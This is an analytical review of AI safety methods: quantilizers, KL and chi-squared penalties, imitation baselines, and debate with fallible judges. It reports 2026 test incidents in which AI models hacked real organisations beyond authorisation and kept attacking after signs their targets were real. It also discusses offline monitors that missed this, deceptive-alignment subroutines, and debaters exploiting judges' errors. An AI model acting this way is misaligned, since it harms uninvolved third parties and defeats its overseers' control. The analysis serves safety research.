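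Q-learning learns the value of an action only when the plant carries it out, and the proof that it converges requires infinitely many updates for every action in every situation. If the operator always stops the agent from opening the fatal valve, the agent never learns that opening it is fatal. It may keep trying for years without an accident, until the operator is briefly distracted. An investigator would then report that the operator had failed to intervene.

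### "No worse than the human would have done"

After an accident, a developer might argue that a human would have done no better. This is a sound standard if the system takes over a job a person would otherwise do, starts from the same position, and makes about as many decisions. For example, if a system under these conditions replaces the operator of a chemical plant and destroys the plant no more often than the operator would have, the replacement has not made anyone less safe. The comparison does not show whether the plant was safe enough under the human operator.

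The standard fails if the system has changed the situation the human faces. At the plant with two reactors, we learn nothing by asking what the operator would have done at the moment of the explosion, because the operator did open the valve. A fair comparison would use an operator who has run the plant alone and never dealt with the alternating schedule.

It can also fail because the stakes have grown. Suppose 1,000 plants each have an operator with a 1 per cent chance of blowing up the plant in a given year. If their errors are independent, about ten plants explode each year, and the chance of losing all 1,000 is practically zero. Now suppose copies of a single system run all the plants. Each copy has the same 1 per cent chance of blowing up its plant, but they share the same flaw, so they all fail together. The expected number of explosions is still ten a year, but about once a century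 all 1,000 plants explode in the same year, which would be much harder to recover from.

Finally, the comparison assumes that a person would have done the job at all. Developers run some tests of AI systems more than 100,000 times, which no human team would do.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

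Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would concern how the models themselves behave. It still said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", rather than leaving them to its partner.

The following week, Meta announced that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company's systems during a test. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz quote a Meta spokesperson who attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular confirmed that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and said it was writing a white paper on how to run such tests securely. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

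The human policy here is that of the people who set up the tests, and the developers relied for safety on those people never misconfiguring the test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on this configuration as a single layer of defence. The configuration error was one cause of the harm, since the models could not have reached anybody's systems without it. The models also got a false belief from people, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.

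But the models then came across evidence against that belief. In its first report, Anthropic made a comparison close to "no worse than the human would have done", and the comparison did not favour the model. Claude Mythos 5 had gone so far that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer just a test.

By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company disclosed a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

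To find out how much the false belief had mattered, Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. If a mistaken belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should prevent it.

- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
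- An unreleased research model had stopped of its own accord in the original run, as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on.

On this evidence, clearer instructions from people might well have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but the human error explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. The research model seemed much more cautious in its original run than in the reruns, which shows how misleading a single run can be.

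The number of tests matters too. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a human team doing 100 such exercises would have a 0.4 per cent chance of causing an incident. So a model no worse than a person in each exercise could still cause incidents that human testers would almost certainly never have caused.

While it made changes, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and introduced a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave the test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, and state exactly which systems the model may target.

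Testers should also now phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This removes the assumption that the human policy configures the environment correctly. If someone leaves internet access on by mistake, an instruction to stay offline still applies, whereas a model given only the false claim has no such instruction.

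Extra layers of defence can fail together, because a monitor can make the same factual error as the model, just as several operators can trust the same mislabelled gauge. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

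In a separate test that July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so nobody could attribute its behaviour to a misconfigured connection. The model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports the findings the institute and Anthropic published in October. In the institute's follow-up tests, the model often continued even when testers told it that its targets were real people uninvolved in the exercise. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models under similar conditions. The human decisions were much the same for all four models, so most of that difference must come from the models.

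## Staying close to a trusted policy that sometimes errs badly

A developer can make a system about as safe as a person by having it imitate one, but most developers want something better than an imitation. A common compromise is to train the system to score well while limiting how far it may depart from a base policy, which is a policy the developers already trust. At the chemical plant, the base policy could be the operator or a model that predicts what the operator will do. The developers hope the system will keep the operator's good habits and get better results. But the base policy also includes the operator's one-in-a-million mistake, and some limits allow that mistake to become far more likely than others do.

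### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one of the simplest limits in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random. If q is 0.1 and the base policy is the plant operator, the quantilizer acts as the operator would on the tenth of occasions when the operator's actions score highest.

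Let B(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a. The quantilizer takes a with probability B(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and never takes it otherwise, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a),

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. If the operator opens the fatal valve with probability one in a million and q is 0.001, the quantilizer opens it with probability at most one in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if the score ranks opening the valve among the best actions.

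The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, but the base policy's expected harm must be small. *when to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that designers may forget to penalise some failures, but should not overlook the ones they often commit themselves. This argument is reasonable for badly set temperatures, but less reassuring about an explosion that the operator has never caused.

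The bound weakens over many steps. Suppose the system quantilizes each decision separately with q at 0.001, and the score always favours opening the valve. The plant then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, compared with 99.9 per cent under the operator. The probability of a disaster can increase even more when it takes several unlikely steps, because the factors multiply. If the operator bypasses an interlock once in 1,000 times and then opens the valve once in 1,000 times, both happen together once in a million times. A system that quantilizes both steps with the same q could do both every time. Even with q at 0.5, a sequence of ten steps can become about 1,000 times as likely.

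Quantilizing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 1/q, but the system improves very little on the operator. Suppose the operator picks the better of two temperatures half the time, and a plan consists of 1,000 such choices. The best thousandth of the operator's plans get about 553 choices right on average. Quantilizing each choice separately with q at 0.5 would get all 1,000 right.

MIRI's summary acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base policy. It also answers the objection that an agent that settles for a good result might build another agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base policy hardly ever would, though, as with any action, it could be up to 1/q times as likely to do it as the base policy.

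### What a KL penalty limits

Developers of language models have commonly used a softer limit. They start with a model trained to predict text, learn a scoring function from human ratings, and then fine-tune the model to maximise

average score − λ × KL(P‖B), where KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/B(a)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each action is as under the trusted policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

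Suppose training raises the probability of the fatal action from ε to p and leaves the proportions of all other actions unchanged. The divergence is then

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

If the trusted policy takes the fatal action with a probability ε of one in a million, a KL divergence of 1 nat is enough to raise that probability to a p of about 9.5 per cent, and 13.8 nats is enough to make the action certain. At 1 nat, the action has become 95,000 times as likely, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change over the new policy's actions. The logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and it gets a weight of less than a tenth in that average. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has a q of 0.37 and could raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a million, because quantilization limits the largest increase in any action's probability.

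Whether training does this depends on the score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ is the base policy with each probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the score is mistakenly one point higher for the fatal action than for everything else, and λ is 0.1, the odds of taking that action rise by a factor of 22,000 and its probability becomes 2.2 per cent. If λ is 0.05, the probability becomes 99.8 per cent.

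If the score rated the action correctly, the action would be rarer than it is under the operator. The danger is that the score contains the same mistake the operator makes. If the people who rated the plans also think the interlock makes an explosion impossible, the shortcut that the operator occasionally takes will get a high score.

### Scores that are occasionally very wrong

In practice, a learned score always contains some error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the true value plus an error, and studies whether a KL penalty can still lead to good results. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

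If a score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there is provably a policy with an average score as high as you like and a divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose the base policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds a million once in a trillion answers. A new policy that gave such answers once in 10,000 times would raise the average score by at least 100, with a divergence of only about 0.002 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would have a divergence of about 100 nats.

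The new policy behaves as before 9,999 times in 10,000, so its true value may hardly change despite the excellent score. This is disappointing but not dangerous, unless the highly scored answers are disasters. If they are, a disaster that the base policy would cause once in a trillion decisions now happens once in 10,000, and the measured divergence barely reflects it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would receive an extreme score. Producing the best example they found 1 per cent of the time would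 raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats.

This is some evidence that the KL penalty was not masking such a problem in those two models. But Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent of true value in practice, and they warn that future reward models could be heavy-tailed. Capping the score prevents the average from growing without limit, but a fatal action can still get the highest score.

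### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to penalise large ratios more heavily. The chi-squared divergence, χ², does this by averaging P(a)/B(a) − 1 over the new policy's actions. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so making an action 95,000 times as likely raises χ² much more than it raises KL. Raising a one-in-a-million event to probability p gives a χ² of about p² × 1,000,000, so a limit of 1 keeps p to about 0.1 per cent.

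The table compares the three limits. Each row lists the KL and χ² divergences of one quantilizer and how likely a one-in-a-million event could become under a limit of that size.

| Quantilizer | Its KL, in nats | Its χ² | Most the quantilizer allows | Most the χ² limit allows | Most the KL limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.37 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.0003% | 0.13% | 9.5% |
| q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
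| q = 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from χ². They assume that the score and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. If training raises the average score by g standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. With r at 0.9, χ² at 1 and g at 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63 standard deviations. With r at 0.5, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.27.

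At the plant, r is hard to estimate. Suppose ordinary decisions vary in value by about one point, an explosion loses 10,000 points, and the score leaves out explosions but is otherwise perfect. If an explosion happens once in a million decisions, explosions account for most of the variance in the true reward, so the true correlation is only about 0.1. But if the operator's logs contain no explosion, the correlation in the logs is exactly 1, and the formula implies no penalty is needed. A log of a million decisions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no explosion. The theorem is correct, but engineers who rely on accident-free records could use it to justify removing the protection.

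As a second change, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting the difference between actions cannot, in general, guarantee any improvement in the true reward over long horizons.

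In that simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. Penalising differences in actions alone gave −73.4 thousand with KL and −74.8 thousand with χ², both slightly worse than the base policy. Penalising differences in situations and actions together gave −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with χ². Most of the improvement came from including situations, and switching from KL to χ² added little.

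In their language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and unpenalised training scored 9.16. Training with a KL penalty scored 16.81 and with a χ² penalty 16.94, but that difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Both penalised scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which developers who cannot see the true reward would have to guess. The χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths. Situations made no difference here because the model gave a single answer, but they could matter a lot for AI agents that take many steps.

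### Staying close to a model of the operator

So far, the base policy could be the operator. In practice it is usually a model that predicts people, and a system that stays close to the model may not stay close to the people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain why in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*.

Suppose an operator never opens the valve, but a model of the operator gives opening it a probability of one in a million because the training data cannot rule it out. By the usual measure, the model is an excellent imitation. Fine-tuning with a KL limit of 1 nat from the model can raise this probability to 9.5 per cent. The new policy is close to the model, and the model is close to the operator, but the new policy's KL divergence from the operator is infinite. Training an imitator keeps KL(operator‖model) small, which means the model gives a reasonable probability to everything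 the operator does. Safety depends on KL(new policy‖operator), which is large if the new policy does things the operator would not.

More data may not solve this, even if it improves the model. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about people, and more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about the operator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event E, then predicts that the operator will pursue maximum reward. No data collected before E can distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

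When E happens, a trained agent can switch to the behaviour that these hypotheses predict. Its total divergence from the imitator for the rest of its life is then at most about Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is again the length of the shortest program, U is the goal, and d is a small constant. The remaining term depends on the agent's target reward v and the probability ξ that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The theorem shows that for any v below the maximum, some policy with a divergence this small achieves more than v.

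If these programs take 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of text, the divergence is roughly 6,900 nats, which averages only 0.007 nats per decision over a million decisions. The result does not depend on how careful the operator is or, directly, on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Ebtekar and Cohen's cautious agent relies on similar hypotheses, in which the world changes after a first event. A small probability of disaster is enough to deter that agent, whereas the result here shows that a small probability of inhuman behaviour is enough to permit such behaviour.

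No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they trained another to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. By design, the teacher could not exceed a total KL limit of 10 or 20 nats in each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each silent reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the base model also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat version 85 per cent of the time.

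Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teacher-student conversations looks like this, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the silences were at least as frequent. A small divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring, because one early departure can change everything that follows.

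The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that training can find simple, inhuman behaviour to which a model of people still assigns some probability. It does not show that the most highly rewarded behaviour will usually be simple, or that real systems will change their behaviour only after a new event.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses put the chance of opening the valve at one in 10,000, one in a million and zero, the imitator uses zero. These minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. A policy within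 a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the demonstrator.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced this imitator and showed that its requests for help become rare. Nobody yet knows how to approximate it well with a large model. Even an exact version would only restore closeness to the operator. The KL penalty would then completely rule out actions the operator never takes, but not those the operator almost never takes. The plant operator opens the valve once in a million decisions, and a KL divergence of 1 nat still allows that to rise to 9.5 per cent.

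### Is an imitation of people a safe base policy?

Without further training for reward, only the compounding errors described earlier systematically amplify the small probabilities. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even very advanced imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes systems towards good imitation.

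This fits the result about KL penalties. An ideal imitator may assign a tiny probability to inhuman behaviour, and the danger comes from adding an optimiser that searches for it.

Deceptive alignment is the hardest objection to dismiss. Training could produce a system containing a subroutine with its own goals. The subroutine would imitate people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goals once training ended. Because the imitation would be perfect, nobody could detect the subroutine from the training data.

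Cohen and Hutter reply first that such a subroutine would need to represent itself as part of a lasting world that its outputs can change, and predicting people does not require this. Their second reply is that during training, the subroutine would contribute only by approving the output of whatever part of the system does the imitating. A component that approved every output would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the subroutine or put its parameters to better use.

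They admit that the second reply isn't conclusive. It depends on the system's architecture, and is harder to make if the same parameters are used for both the subroutine and the imitation. Reasoning from ignorance like this can make deception seem unlikely, but it can't establish that the probability is low enough for a safety case.

The main argument also relies on how people behave when they don't have total power. A good imitator of someone with unprecedented power would do whatever that person would do, but the training data contain no examples of people with such power. Most people would surely not choose extinction, but they might make other irreversible mistakes. The argument covers only extinction, so it gives no assurance about the plant.

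### Kosoy's bound relative to the user

Kosoy has proposed limiting the harm itself instead of the difference in behaviour. Her Hippocratic principle is, informally, that an AI system should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than they would be if the user managed alone.

Her earlier version makes the comparison more precise. It compares a scenario in which the baseline policy runs things until some event S with one in which the AI system does. S can be any event the system can observe, such as the arrival of a better control system. After S, both scenarios continue with the best policy according to the user's beliefs and preferences. The system's "dangerousness" is the expected value of the baseline scenario minus that of the AI scenario.

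Suppose a new control system arrives after 10,000 decisions and will earn a million points if the plant is still standing. The operator earns one point per decision and has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the plant intact until then. An AI earns 1.2 points per decision but has only a 98 per cent chance. Before the new system arrives, the AI earns about 1,900 points more than the operator on average. Over the whole period it earns about 8,000 points less, because it is more likely to destroy the plant and lose the later million points. Kosoy includes S in the definition to count such losses.

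Both scenarios start from the same position, as in Plaut and colleagues' stricter comparison, and the guarantee is only as good as the baseline.

Kosoy introduced this bound because she saw a danger in asking only that a system do nearly as well as possible by the user's beliefs. A theorem of that kind guarantees nothing if those beliefs are too complicated for the system to model accurately. She worries that a system could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to know that it shouldn't. For example, it might learn enough about the operator's beliefs to raise output, but miss an exception that the operator would consider obvious, such as never draining a reactor during a shift change.

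She therefore wants the bound on dangerousness to hold even when the system has no accurate model of the user. The bound would need weaker assumptions, including that the baseline policy is fairly safe, that most questions are safe to ask, and that the user's beliefs don't change too quickly. A system that understood very little could then follow the baseline and do no more harm than the baseline would.

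The system would need evidence that it can predict the user's judgements before it departs from the baseline. It could draw questions at random from a fixed distribution, predict the user's answers and check its predictions. A long run of correct predictions would show that it rarely errs on questions from that distribution, without any assumption about how the user thinks. But that distribution may rarely contain the questions that matter most for an unusual plan.

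Kosoy thinks such a bound may be achievable, but she also sees a problem. A system might correctly predict that the operator will approve a plan, yet be unable to establish that the operator would still approve after hearing a good argument against it. Checking more answers can't rule out an objection that nobody has raised yet.

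## Human judges whose mistakes follow a pattern

Debate is one way to look for objections that nobody has raised. One AI system, usually called Alice, proposes an answer, and another, called Bob, earns a reward for showing that the answer is wrong. A human judge decides who wins, and engineers use the verdicts to train both systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for questions too hard for people to judge directly.

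The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends it by tracing each step, and Bob disputes a step that relies on a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to check a version number.

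In the theory, the complete argument is a tree. If every claim splits into two smaller ones and this happens 20 times, the tree ends in about a million simple questions, and the debate reaches only one of them. The theory assumes that the result would be safe if the human answered all million. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers this a strong assumption. A judge who errs on one simple question in 1,000 would give about 1,000 wrong answers across the whole tree, and asking the questions again would correct only the random errors.

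### How training finds the judge's errors

Suppose reactor 2 is still under pressure and Alice claims it is safe to drain. Because the claim is false, at least one part of her argument must be false too, and an honest Bob has to attack that part. But the judge trusts a mislabelled gauge that reads zero. If the only false part depends on that gauge, the judge will look at the gauge and side with Alice, even though Bob's attack is truthful.

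Training can lead Alice to use this argument even if she starts with no plan to deceive. Suppose that at first only one in 1,000 of her arguments for false claims relies on the gauge, and that only those win. If each round of training doubles the odds that she uses a winning argument, about half of her arguments for false claims will rely on the gauge after ten rounds, and 99.9 per cent will after 20. The judge will then be wrong in almost every debate about a false claim, even though an engineer who tests the judge on ordinary questions will still measure an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

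Bob can also use the judge's errors. If a second gauge wrongly shows high pressure, he can cite it to defeat a true claim that a reactor is safe to drain.

### Letting Bob overwrite some answers

Irving's proposal assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a stated distribution, but not which ones. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of that distribution. If the debate reaches a question in his set, he may replace the human's answer with whatever he likes. The judge accepts Alice's claim only if she wins anyway.

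This works because, if the assumption is true, the set of questions the human gets wrong is small enough for Bob to choose, so he could correct every mistake. A claim that survives the best Bob can do would also have survived with a judge who made no mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.002, so Bob may overwrite two answers. The judge accepts the claim that reactor 2 is safe to drain if most answers to a fixed list of questions support it.

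| Is draining safe? | Human's mistakes | Answers in favour | After Bob overwrites two | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Rejected |
| Yes | 0 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Accepted |
| Yes | 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Rejected |
| Yes | 2 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | Accepted |

If Bob could not overwrite answers, Alice would win the first case and somebody would drain a pressurised reactor. In the third case, the protocol rejects a true claim because the human's mistake and Bob's two changes together make too many answers unfavourable. If the human can make k mistakes and Bob can overwrite k answers, a majority vote needs at least 4k + 1 questions to protect every true claim. If an argument requires every answer to be favourable, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one.

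Bob can't list every question whose answer he would overwrite, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the engineers ask Cliff whether to overwrite the answer, then reset him so that he can't adapt to what has happened. They also test him on random questions to check that he doesn't overwrite too many answers. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that he overwrites fewer than one in 1,000 would take at least 3,000 questions. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

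### Which questions does ε refer to?

Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking. For example, one in 1,000 ordinary questions might be about gauges, compared with nine in ten of the questions trained debaters ask.

If ε is 0.001 and refers to ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite every answer about gauges. Few claims, true or false, will then get past him, because he controls 90 per cent of the answers. If ε refers to the debaters' questions instead, Bob can overwrite only one answer in 1,000. The protocol is then safe only if the human correctly answers 99.9 per cent of the debaters' questions, which training has selected partly because people get them wrong.

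Engineers can learn what the debaters ask by watching them, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. As Irving notes, the limit on human error is still an assumption in both cases.

Wei Dai doubted that people behave sensibly outside a small region of inputs, and asked how anyone could measure ε. For many important questions, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the human's. Irving replied with roughly two options. When a larger or more expert team with more time can give better answers and the distribution is known, comparing the team's answers with the judge's gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, engineers can increase ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce it a little.

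The first option misses any error that the judge and the expert team share, such as trusting the same gauge. The second, which Irving admits "isn't amazing", sets ε according to how much caution the engineers can tolerate. If the human is wrong on 2 per cent of questions and the system becomes useless once ε exceeds 1 per cent, this method will set ε too low.

The error rate may also change during the debate. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction.

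Dai also objects that all the answers that matter may fit within the fraction that Bob can overwrite. He imagines replacing the human with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob can overwrite the answers to them all, so Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Similarly, questions about reactor 2 might be only one in a million of the questions people ask about chemical plants.

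Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε. The objection is that the protocol would be less useful because it would reject true claims, not that it would accept false ones. Engineers could measure ε using only questions about reactor 2, which would leave Bob fewer relevant answers to overwrite. But they would then have to assume that the operator is nearly always right about that reactor, including after a wash.

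### Flaws that neither debater can find

Irving's analysis also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people, described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

In her best-known example, a debater named Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows her opponent, Bob, that the claim is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but not which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more. If an argument has one hidden flaw, a debater who guesses at random through four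 such rounds will find it in only one debate in 10,000.

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with this problem, Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original claim.
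4. If Alice correctly predicted the direction in which the estimate would move, she earns a reward proportional to the change, and Bob loses the same amount. If she was wrong, she pays Bob.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

In an argument with ten ranges and one hidden flaw, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his belief that the whole claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice can't find the flaw either, she will usually choose a true subclaim. Bob's estimate is then wrong by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

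The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists for every Alice, but its procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so it cannot be run in practice. Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice. The proof's upper bound on his size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims per round.

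Bob must also be able to work out whatever Alice knows. Irving says this should hold if the two models are similar and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is much stronger.

### Arguments that depend on tiny changes

The protocol lets Bob defeat a dishonest Alice by being slightly doubtful about everything. But an honest Alice may also have an argument that collapses if every part is slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related to one another. (Here ε is a doubt about each subclaim, not the fraction of answers that Bob can overwrite.)

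In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 300 studies, 200 are positive, and removing the majority requires overturning 50 of those. If the 50 are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25 per cent chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear. The probability of losing the majority is therefore four times the probability that a given positive study is overturned, so ρ is 4.

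A proof with 300 steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has a one-in-300 chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 300. ρ can't exceed q in an argument with q subclaims. The protocol is therefore most useful when ρ is much smaller than q, as in the drug example, although an argument with 300 studies would have to be rearranged into small groups.

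An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debate moves to a subclaim. If d is 3, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which is far too small for training to detect.

Alice will lose if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim. If her claim is false, Bob can still win on average, whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest using a computer to check mathematical proofs and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

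The original theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used a condition on the probability of each subclaim given the others. A July 2026 revision replaced that with the condition above, which concerns the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Barnes was impressed by the original theoretical work but didn't think it should much change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had asked how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both instead of distinguishing them. She was more enthusiastic about experiments on making debate work in practice than about pure theory. One hope she listed is that honest debaters can usually give a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare.

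### The judge in the final round

Stability limits the harm from small doubts about subclaims, but it doesn't protect against a judge who is confidently wrong, because the theorem treats the human's judgement in the last round as the truth. The last round also carries the largest reward, which is 64 times the first round's when ρ is 4 and d is 3.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of judges with patterned mistakes in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. Suppose the judge believes reassuring claims and disbelieves alarming ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word a false one reassuringly. If Bob gives his honest estimate, he loses when the judge agrees with her. If he predicts the judge's answer instead, she can find wordings that the judge answers inconsistently. Bob must then disagree with either the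 judge or his own earlier estimates, and Alice earns a reward either way.

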